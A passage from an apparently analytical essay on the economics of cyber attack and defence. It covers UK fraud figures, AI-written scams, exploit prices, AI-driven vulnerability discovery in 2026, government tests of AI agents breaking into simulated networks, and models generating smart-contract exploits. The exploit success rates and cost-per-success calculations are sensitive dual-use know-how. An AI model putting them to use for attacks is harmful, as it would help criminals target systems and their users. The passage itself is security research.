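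The thousand-to-one ratio does not by itself support that conclusion. Spending $100 on defense is worthwhile if it prevents $150 of losses, even when the remaining losses are only 10 cents. The choice depends on whether the last dollar spent on antivirus software prevents more loss than one more dollar of policing would, which can't be calculated from the surveys' totals. A stronger argument for arrests is that governments had made little use of them.

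Some British evidence suggests that spending on prevention reduces fraud. Banks fund a specialist police unit for payment crime, which UK Finance credits with preventing £64.9 million of theft in 2024 and £273 million in 2025. These figures are estimates of crimes that did not happen, and the fourfold rise suggests that they may depend on a few large cases.

### The current record

In 2025, criminals stole £1.28 billion from customers of British banks and card companies. They took £703 million without the account holder's permission and tricked customers into sending them the other £576 million. The number of cases rose by 11 percent to a record 4.06 million.

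Whether defenders were winning or losing against card fraud in 2025 depends on the measure. Cases rose by 11 percent, but losses were flat and the loss rate fell. The average case cost £158, down from £410 in 2015. Banks say they stopped 69 percent of attempted card fraud by value, up from 61 percent in 2016. That share is probably too high, because the total prevented may include repeated attempts on the same card. Clayton noted in 2019 that payment fraud had also risen worldwide, but that card sales had risen more.

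By contrast, losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose 19 percent in a year. Britain's instant-payment system moved roughly £4 trillion in 2024, so the loss rate is only about a penny per £100, but each case costs the victim far more than card fraud does. The average investment scam took nearly £15,000.

Defenders have again pushed some fraud into other kinds of scam. British banks now check whether the name on a payment matches the account, which helps when a criminal poses as the victim's lawyer and sends new bank details. These redirection scams made up more than half of losses from payments that victims were tricked into making in 2020, and less than a quarter in 2025. The name check doesn't help when the victim intends to pay a fake investment firm, believing it is real. Losses to fake sellers, investments, romances and prizes rose by 35 percent, to £437 million.

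American totals are larger. The FBI's internet crime report for 2024 lists $16.6 billion in reported losses, a third more than the year before. That is about $49 per American, and it excludes losses by victims who never filed a complaint.

### Britain's mandatory refunds

Britain has also changed who pays when people are tricked into sending money to criminals. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims who send money to a British account, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so a bank that lets criminals open accounts now pays part of the cost.

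Banks refunded 88 percent of the losses that the rule covered in its first year. Across all payments that people were tricked into making, including those abroad, victims got back 61 percent of their losses in 2025, up from 56 percent in 2024 but slightly below the 62 percent of 2023, when many banks were following a voluntary code. The 88 percent figure therefore overstates the rule's effect on the average victim.

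Some people feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless or tempt them to falsely claim they had been scammed. If they were right, cases should have risen most where refunds improved most.

| Type of scam | Losses returned, 2024 | Losses returned, 2025 | Change in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods that never arrive | 62% | 78% | +5% |
| Romance | 62% | 67% | +22% |
| Investment | 46% | 48% | +26% |

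The pattern is the opposite. The evidence is weak, since it covers only three types of scam over one year, and many of the investment and romance scams began before the rule did. But there is no sign so far that refunds caused the increase. There is also no sign that making banks pay has reduced the total, although Anderson's argument might lead one to expect a reduction.

One reason may be that banks see these scams late. Two-thirds of tricked-payment cases begin online and 17 percent begin by phone or text, yet banks are the only businesses that must repay victims. UK Finance calls this an "asymmetry of liability" and wants technology and telecom companies to contribute. It represents the banks, which would gain, but Anderson used the same logic against British banks. In one trial, information from banks helped a large platform detect 30 percent more fraudulent advertisements. A platform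 that does not pay for the fraud has less reason to use such information routinely.

### Scam compounds

Many of the messages behind these scams come from compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs hold workers captive and force them to write to strangers. The UN human rights office reported in 2023 that gangs held at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. The United States Institute of Peace estimated in 2024 that such gangs steal about $64 billion a year worldwide. The UN's drugs and crime office put losses in East and Southeast Asia at $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023. These figures cover different areas and rest on incomplete reports, so they are only a rough guide to the scale.

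Even the lowest of these figures is about 90 times the $200 million that Rao and Reiley estimated for the whole spam business. Defenders could easily outspend spammers, but it is much less clear that they outspend the scam gangs, especially if one counts only spending aimed at scams and not all bank security spending.

### AI voices and AI-written scams

Companies that sell fraud detection report steep increases and often blame AI. Two of them, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, wrote the foreword to UK Finance's report. BioCatch counted 62 percent more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions, and Nasdaq Verafin estimated that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion. Britain produces about 3 percent of the world's output, so a proportional share of those losses would be around £13 billion, ten times what its banks recorded. Unreported fraud could explain part of the gap. The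 rise in attempts is easier to square with the 7 percent rise in successful cases that banks recorded, because they may have blocked most of the extra attempts.

UK Finance classifies scams by the story the criminal told and not by whether they used AI, so its data allow only a rough check on the effect of voice cloning. Cloning should be most useful to someone pretending to be a bank, the police, a relative or the victim's boss. In 2025, losses to criminals posing as banks or police fell to £55.5 million and losses to other impersonators to £36.9 million, both the lowest since 2020. Losses to fake bosses fell to £5.6 million. If voice cloning had caused a wave of successful impersonation in Britain, it should be visible in these figures. Cloned voices may still have kept losses from falling further, and fake videos of celebrities may have helped investment scams.

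A single scam can be very large. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. That was several times the total that British bank customers lost in 2025 to criminals posing as bosses.

Experiments show what AI tools can do, though loss statistics do not yet show how often criminals use them. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent test emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked a link. Generic scam emails got 12 percent of recipients to click, and emails that human experts had tailored to each person got 54 percent. Emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself also got 54 percent, and they took almost none of an expert's time.

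### The cost of talking to people who will not pay

Herley explained in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) why the scammer's time matters so much. Sending a million emails costs little, but someone must then correspond with each person who answers, often for weeks, and most of them drop out before paying. A ridiculous story puts off skeptics at the start, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible. The difficulty of picking out profitable victims also limits other attackers, but here the victims identify themselves by replying.

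Suppose that a plausible email brings 1,000 replies and 20 payments of $2,000, and an absurd one brings 100 replies and 12 payments.

| Cost of each conversation | Profit from the plausible email | Profit from the absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$10,000 | $19,000 |
| $1 | $39,000 | $23,900 |

At $50 per conversation, the plausible email loses money although it finds more victims. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the plausible email becomes more profitable than the absurd one, and eight more people lose $2,000 each. The scammer can also go after smaller sums. The absurd email needs payments of more than $417 to profit at $50 per conversation, but only about $8 at $1. Volunteers who waste scammers' time also become a weaker defense, because each conversation costs the gang $1 rather than $50.

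*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) suggests that this change has begun. From interviews with 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations, it estimated that 87 percent of the work is structured conversation that AI could take over, and found that gangs already use language models widely. In its experiment, volunteers chatted with a human and with an AI system over several days. Afterward, 46 percent complied with a request from the AI and 18 percent with one from the human. The request was harmless, so the result does not show that people would hand over their savings as readily.

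AI does not make the money easier to collect. Someone must still own the account that receives it, and criminals often recruit people, known as money mules, to lend them theirs. British banks disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025. Receiving accounts are a choke point, much like the banks that handled payments for spammers. The receiving bank now pays half of each refund, so it has a reason to find mules' accounts. The refund rule does not cover money that victims move to their own cryptocurrency accounts and then send to the scammer.

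## The cost of finding, selling and fixing software flaws

Hackers who need a flaw to get into a system can look for one themselves or buy one. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a product's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. If breaking a system costs at least $1,000, it can protect $100 from a thief who wants money. That protection fails if the thief can use the same flaw ten times, which is easy when thousands of companies run the same product.

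Schechter suggested that companies could measure this cost by offering rewards, now usually called bug bounties. Suppose a company pays $50,000 for every new vulnerability reported in its own product and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less would presumably have claimed the money, so the cost to break the product is at least $50,000. If the company can buy a working exploit for a rival's product for $20,000, the cost to break that product is at most $20,000.

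Both inferences depend on who responds to the offer. Reports may stop because good researchers are busy elsewhere, and a spy agency that finds a flaw will keep it secret whatever the reward. An honest tester who sells an exploit to a software company for $20,000 might refuse to sell it to a criminal at any price. Ozment (2004) treated Schechter's scheme as an auction and used auction theory to improve it, but also described fundamental problems with the concept.

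### Exploit prices and bounties

Brokers such as Zerodium and Crowdfense buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. Some publish what they will pay, and they offer the most for attacks that take over a phone remotely, often without the owner clicking on anything.

| Date | Who made the offer | Top offer | For an attack on |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million | iPhone |
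| August 2016 | Apple (bounty) | $200,000 | iPhone |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | iPhone |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million | Android |
| November 2019 | Google (bounty) | $1 million, or $1.5 million for a preview version | Google's Pixel phones |
| December 2019 | Apple (bounty) | $1 million, or $1.5 million for a test version | iPhone |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero, a Russian broker | $20 million | iPhone or Android |
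| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | iPhone |
| October 2025 | Apple (bounty) | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | iPhone |

The rise suggests that Apple and Google have made phones harder to break into, but prices also rise when more governments want exploits. They can fall when supply increases. In May 2020 Zerodium temporarily stopped buying some kinds of iPhone exploit because researchers had offered it too many. These figures are offers, not sale prices, and a broker may advertise $20 million partly to attract attention.

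Apple's bounties can take some exploits off the market without matching the brokers' prices, because many researchers will accept less money to sell legally, publish their work and avoid helping a government spy on people. Attackers can spread a high price over many victims, as CL0P did with the Accellion exploit. A $7 million exploit used on 1,000 phones costs $7,000 per phone. Phones are also among the best-protected products, but attackers can get into a company through a neglected file server instead.

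### Do the flaws run out?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders can eventually reach saturation if repairs use up the supply of flaws. Eric Rescorla tested whether repairs do this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, when one public database was adding 1,307 vulnerabilities a year. He grouped flaws by the age of the software that contained them and found no clear decline in discoveries as the software got older. This fits his argument that defensive searching barely reduces the attacker's supply. Announcing a repair also shows attackers how to break into systems whose owners have not installed it, so on this evidence defensive bug hunting might not be worth its cost.

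Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in 2006. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security, and traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the code that contained them. About 62 percent were in code written before that period, and reports of flaws in that code became significantly rarer over time. The decline was slow, since half of these older flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported. The result implies that hunting for bugs makes software more secure if developers leave the code alone and keep searching for years. New code brings new flaws, so a company that rewrites its product every year may never get this benefit.

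In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the group's stock. At that rate, an attacker with ten zero-days would lose a little over one every two years to other people's discoveries.

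A small chance of preventing a large loss can justify the search for flaws, even though that rate seems to support Rescorla. Suppose that finding and fixing a flaw costs $10,000, and that attackers who found it would do $1 million of damage. If there is a 5.7 percent chance that they would find it within a year, fixing it prevents $57,000 of damage on average. The true chance may be higher. In a 2017 study of flaws reported in browsers and Android, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that 15 to 20 percent had a second discoverer within a year. The flaws kept by RAND's group were hard enough to find to be worth keeping, so other people were probably less likely to discover them than ordinary flaws.

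All of these studies measured people searching by hand or with simple tools, and none could show what would happen if searching became far cheaper.

### Cheap discovery in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws, before comparable models became widely available. On May 22 Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

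Other software companies also began repairing far more flaws. Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for November 2025* (Ullrich, 2025) counted 80 flaws in that month's release, and *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026) counted 418. The October 2026 release fixed over 1,400, more than Microsoft had fixed in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume. By mid-November, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded worldwide that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026).

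These totals count the flaws people have found, not all the flaws in the software. The security company VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of them and that this share has stayed steady. If so, the number of exploited flaws should have roughly doubled along with the total. But Open Source Security (2026), a podcast that interviewed VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, reported in August that the number was not growing from year to year, so exploitation had not risen as fast as discovery by then. Exploitation may have caught up in the autumn, or the counts may cover different periods.

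Serious flaws may be running out in curl, a free program for transferring data that Apple and Microsoft build into their operating systems, even though the total number found is growing. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he and the other maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. That is about a third of all the vulnerabilities they have fixed since the 1990s, so decades of careful work had left many for better tools to find. Most are minor, however. When curl released 22 repairs on October 14, one was for a flaw rated high, only the third with that rating since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*).

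Different AI tools also seem to find the same flaws, which would help defenders. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Stenberg thinks that if Anthropic had not found curl's latest flaws, someone else with an AI model probably would have. If attackers' tools overlap as much, each repair removes more of their supply than one would expect from RAND's 5.7 percent. These cases don't show how often the tools overlap, though. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's list as further evidence that other people find the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines those duplicates as repeats of its own findings.

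### Judging the reports

Anthropic's public records, including *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and Garrity's September count show how far fixes to open-source software have fallen behind the discovery of flaws.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude had found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
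| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The higher count of 629 includes fixes that maintainers released without answering the report (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Maintainers had therefore patched between 4 and 12 percent of the reported flaws. That share should rise, because many of the reports were recent and software makers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But between September and November, Claude added about 57 possible flaws for every one that maintainers patched.

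Most of the gap arises before a maintainer sees anything. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November, according to Anthropic (2026). In October, the company wrote in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Outsiders can't easily check the remainder. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Withholding details of unrepaired flaws is normal, since publishing them would help attackers. However, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each reported finding, so anyone can later verify that the company did not change the description.

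The firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they checked, but a confirmed flaw isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, an attacker could rarely reach it. In November Anthropic sent the curl project 45 reports that no person had checked. Stenberg and his colleagues concluded that 41 of them, or 91 percent, described real problems. Only five of these were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. Of the remaining four reports, three did not describe bugs and one proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. Curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, so another project might have classed more of the reports as vulnerabilities.

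Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers decide what to read first. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

Maintainers spend time on worthless reports even when they reject every one. If one report in twenty is real and each takes three hours to check, a team spends 60 hours for every real flaw. In 2025 curl received so many useless AI-written reports that fewer than one in twenty was real. Its own bounties had made the problem worse by giving people an incentive to send such reports, so curl stopped paying bounties in January 2026. The reports improved during 2026, but their number grew, and the good ones take longer to deal with. In October curl started requiring people to post reports of low and medium severity publicly, so that anyone could help judge them.

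### Paying for repairs

Paid developers who own their code have repaired flaws much faster than volunteers. In May, Anthropic reported that maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws it had reported to them. Over three weeks, business customers using a Claude tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws of all kinds. Anthropic says the businesses were faster largely because open-source repairs usually need volunteers. It did not publish how many flaws the businesses found, so we can't compare the shares each group fixed. Mozilla's 271 repairs fit this explanation, since its engineers also had years of practice in releasing updates quickly.

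Fixing the flaws in all 4,866 unfixed reports would cost about $49 million if each took an engineer two full weeks at $1,000 a day, which is a small sum by the standards of AI companies. Hiring the engineers is harder than raising the money, because they have to know the code and the maintainers must still review their changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. Credits pay for AI use, which helps find flaws and draft repairs, but they don't pay maintainers' salaries.

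AI cannot yet reliably patch software flaws without supervision. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else, and the models rarely succeeded. Some patches passed the tests without removing the cause, which is worse than no patch because the maintainer stops looking for the flaw. Easier flaws or newer models might give better results.

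Companies that depend on volunteers also have little reason to pay them, since competitors would get the same repairs for free, as in Varian's model of free-riding. Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except under existing support contracts. Stenberg thought worried companies might buy contracts to keep their access, but none did. He concluded that they were not worried, but a company that expected someone else to pay would not have bought a contract either.

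### Repairs that protect everyone

Optimists argue that defenders have to repair a flaw only once, because everyone can use the patch. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) describes how the programmers Drew Breunig and Simon Willison applied this argument to AI. If companies all use the same open-source library, they can share the cost of having AI search it for flaws, and each gets far more protection than it could buy for its own code. Breunig also noted that attackers spend more on popular libraries. Even so, repairs accumulate, and the flaws attackers find lose their value as patches spread.

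Mozilla's case is the best evidence for this view. Firefox normally updates itself, so 271 repairs could reach most of its users within weeks without any of them paying or doing anything. If AI can also catch flaws before developers release their code, developers might remove flaws faster than new code adds them. Anthropic expects software to become far safer eventually but warns of a dangerous period in which people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, also expect AI to favor attackers in the short term.

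During that period, attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the repair changed, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Crosley reports that a researcher at Anthropic gave an open-weight model the public details of a repaired flaw in Google's Chrome browser. The model produced a working exploit in eight hours, for about $20 and 20 minutes of the researcher's attention. These figures come from a single session. But when an exploit costs $20, attackers often don't need to spend more on zero-days, and when a company installs the patch matters more than either side's budget.

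Some owners want to install a repair but cannot. An American power company asked Stenberg for help after its scanner found an old copy of curl's code, with known vulnerabilities, on a Windows computer. The curl team had already fixed the flaws, but Stenberg had to refuse because thousands of Windows programs install their own copies of the code, and only the maker of the program that had installed this one could safely replace it. The company first had to find out which of its programs was using the file.

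## AI attackers and defenders tested at fixed budgets

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies charge by the token. A limit on how many tokens a model may use on a task therefore also limits what the attempt costs. An experimenter can give the same model the same task with budgets of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens and plot success against spending, which isn't possible with wars or company breaches.

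In these tests the model works as an agent, running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command until it succeeds or its budget runs out. Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran such challenges with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds 4 points, going from 32 million to 64 million also adds about 4 points but takes 32 times as many extra tokens.

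### A simulated attack on a company

AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it 3 times. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That network includes industrial equipment, and in April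 the older version had got stuck in its office systems.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, according to CAISI (2026). Four closed-weight models had finished it by then.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
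|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would finish three times or fewer in about 27 percent of such tests, and six times or more in about 26 percent. The average number of steps is a better guide because it also uses information from the failed attempts.

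### Drew Breunig's argument

The day after AISI published its April results, Drew Breunig proposed a general rule based on them in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. He wrote that to make a system secure, its owner must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend, and that defenders "don't get points for being clever" but "win by paying more."

Bitcoin uses proof of work to decide who adds the next batch of transactions. Computers guess numbers until one finds a number that meets a test, so whoever makes the most guesses wins most often. Breunig thought AI hacking had become similar because the models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens. He added that attackers won't spend more on an exploit than it is worth to them. If an exploit is worth $50,000, the defender needs to spend a little more than $50,000 on searching. Cheaper tokens do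 not reduce that sum, because the attacker can also buy more of them.

Breunig put the price of one Mythos Preview attempt at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens. This is best read as an upper limit, because AI companies charge much less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. An agent rereads its earlier commands and their results at every step, so most of its tokens are ones it reads. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later put the price of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

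The institute did not give a price for Mythos Preview. If its tokens cost five times as much as those of Opus, a run would cost about $425. Each success would then cost about $1,400 at 3 successes in 10, or about $700 at 6 in 10. An expert who charged $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the same 20 hours of work. At Breunig's price and the lower success rate, each success would have cost about $42,000, far more than the expert. A gang with $100,000 could make 235 attempts at $425 each, compared with 8 at Breunig's price.

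Breunig's rule does not depend on the price, but The Last Ones is weak evidence for it because the test has no defender. It cannot show what happens when someone has already searched the network and repaired it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days, spending more than the attacker is neither enough nor always necessary, because the result depends mainly on the share of flaws the defender has found and repaired.

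Breunig also wrote that the models showed no sign of diminishing returns, which is true only in the sense that extra tokens still helped. On the institute's smaller challenges, success rises with the logarithm of the budget, so each extra point of success requires a larger increase in budget than the last.

### Salvatore Sanfilippo's reply

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database software Redis, replied on his blog, antirez, that proof of work is the wrong comparison because guessing numbers is certain to succeed eventually, while searching for bugs is not. Repeated runs of a model on the same code at first follow different lines of reasoning. After enough runs, the model has tried every useful line it is capable of, and its intelligence becomes the limit.

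Suppose a program has ten flaws. A weak model can understand four of them and a strong model nine, and each run has a 30 percent chance of finding any flaw the model can understand. After 20 runs, each model has almost certainly found every flaw it can understand, so another 2,000 runs of the weak model would find nothing new.

Sanfilippo's real example is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD. Finding it requires connecting three facts: the code does not check the start of a range of data, a number can grow too large for the space that holds it, and a branch of the program can then run that its programmers assumed never would. He reported that weak models sometimes pointed to the right lines but did not understand how the problems combined, while somewhat stronger models reported nothing because they made fewer wild guesses. He concluded that better models, and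 earlier access to them, will decide who wins. This is one programmer's experience with one flaw, but the mechanism he describes can be checked against the test results.

The results for weaker models mostly support him. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a buyer could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus run. AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble keeping a long plan going. In a test of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, CAISI reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found no verified solutions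 on the hardest set of challenges.

Breunig's rule works better once a model can sometimes succeed. If Kimi K3 really finishes The Last Ones one time in ten, an attacker who runs it 22 times has a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A model that finishes six times in ten needs three runs to do as well. The weaker model is cheaper overall if each of its runs costs less than about a seventh as much as one of the stronger model's. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that cost per success matters most for attackers with little money who aim at many systems and do not need to succeed every time. Most criminals fit that description better than a spy agency with one target does.

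### What a larger budget buys

The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

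An attacker cannot always replace one long attempt with many short ones. Suppose a model solves a task in 5 percent of attempts with 2 million tokens and in 30 percent with 50 million. Twenty-five short attempts cost the same as one long one, and if they are independent, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But if the task can't be done in 2 million tokens at all, even a thousand short attempts will fail. AISI found that the cost per success was lowest at an intermediate budget. Above that, it rose because the extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong.

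The institute's curves also allow a rough comparison between a larger budget and a newer model. With 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models could reliably complete tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours, so twenty times the budget made the tasks seven times longer. At the smaller budget, task length had been doubling every 4.7 months as new models came out, and at that rate a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. By this estimate, a side with twenty times as many tokens could keep up using a model about a year older than its opponent's.

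A twentyfold advantage in compute probably makes up for less than a year of model progress. AISI found that older models gain less from extra tokens and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten the earlier trend, so a year of progress may now be worth more than before. Zuckerberg's claim that defenders with more compute will stay ahead depends on both sides having equally good models. If criminals got a much better model a year before defenders did, even twenty times as much compute might not make up for it. Likewise, a head start for defenders could be worth as much as a very large budget.

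### Stealing from smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. Anyone can read the code of most large ones, and researchers can run a theft on a private copy of the blockchain, the public record of transactions, to measure how much it would earn. They can then compare the attacker's costs and income in dollars.

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) tested six models on 36 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2021 and 2025. The system wrote an exploit, ran it on a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft, read the errors and tried again, up to five times. Each model had two runs per contract.

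| Model | Average cost of a run | Success within one try | Success within five tries | Contracts exploited in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | $3.59 | 13.9% | 54.2% | 23 of 36 |
| o3 | $0.35 | 12.5% | 43.1% | 19 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.56 | 6.9% | 25.0% | 12 of 36 |
| Qwen3 (open-weight) | $0.03 | 4.2% | 18.1% | 8 of 36 |

Qwen3 cost about 17 cents per success, against $6.60 for o3-pro, but it succeeded on far fewer contracts. For the price of one o3-pro run, a thief could run Qwen3 about 120 times. Gervais and Zhou did not test whether that many runs would close the gap. The second run added two contracts to Qwen3's total and five to o3-pro's.

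They then asked who could afford to search if attackers and defenders had the same tool. Suppose that each scan costs c, that a fraction ρ of contracts have an exploitable flaw worth V, and that each side has an even chance of finding it first. A thief keeps the whole amount. An honest researcher receives a bounty, which is a fraction b of it. Their average gains per scan are

thief: ρV/2 − c

bounty hunter: ρbV/2 − c

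If a scan costs $3, one contract in a thousand is flawed and the bounty is 10 percent of the flaw's value, a thief breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000, while a bounty hunter breaks even only when it is worth $60,000. A single theft of $100,000 would pay for about 33,000 scans, and the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would pay for about 3,300.

This tenfold gap comes from how much honest researchers earn, not from any difference in what the AI can do. It applies only to outsiders who search other people's contracts. A contract's owner loses the whole V in a theft, so it has as much to gain from a scan as the thief does. An owner who scans before putting the contract online doesn't have to race anyone. If the scan always finds the flaw, that owner breaks even at $3,000, half the thief's figure.

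Starting early matters for the same reason. Gervais and Zhou used the actual gaps between a flaw's appearance and the theft to estimate that o3-pro would have produced an exploit in time in 46.5 percent of cases if it had started at once. With a week's delay, the estimate fell to 21 percent.

In a project for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether such a search would be profitable. They ran two models on copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two flaws worth $3,694 in total and cost $3,476 to run, for an average profit of $109 per flaw. A 10 percent bounty would have paid about $185 per flaw, less than the average of $1,738 it cost to find each one.

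Xiao and colleagues also found that, with the same number of tokens, newer Claude models produced 3.4 times as many successful exploits as models from about six months earlier. If the cost fell by a factor of 3.4, the thief's profit would rise from $109 to about $1,300 per flaw, while the bounty hunter would still lose more than $300. Contracts that nobody scans are most at risk, and their owners may be hard to warn. The researchers could not reach the developer of one flawed contract, and a real thief drained about $1,000 from it four days after the AI found the flaw.

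The bigger totals from these tests are weaker evidence of profit. Ten models together found exploits worth $550 million across 405 contracts, but thieves had already robbed those contracts, so the researchers knew they were vulnerable. Some of the older thefts may also have been in the models' training data. The newer benchmark *CyberChainBench* (2026) gives the agent a hint about where the flaw is and does not penalize failed attempts, so a high score would not show that searching unknown contracts is profitable.

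### Attacking and repairing the same software

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agents on both attack and defense, using 40 flaws in 25 real software projects. Companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. In one task, the agent had to find a flaw without being told where it was. In the others, it received a description of a flaw and had to exploit or repair it. It had up to three attempts at each task. The cost per success is the price of the tokens divided by the number of successes.

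| Agent | Finding a flaw | Exploiting a known flaw | Repairing a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
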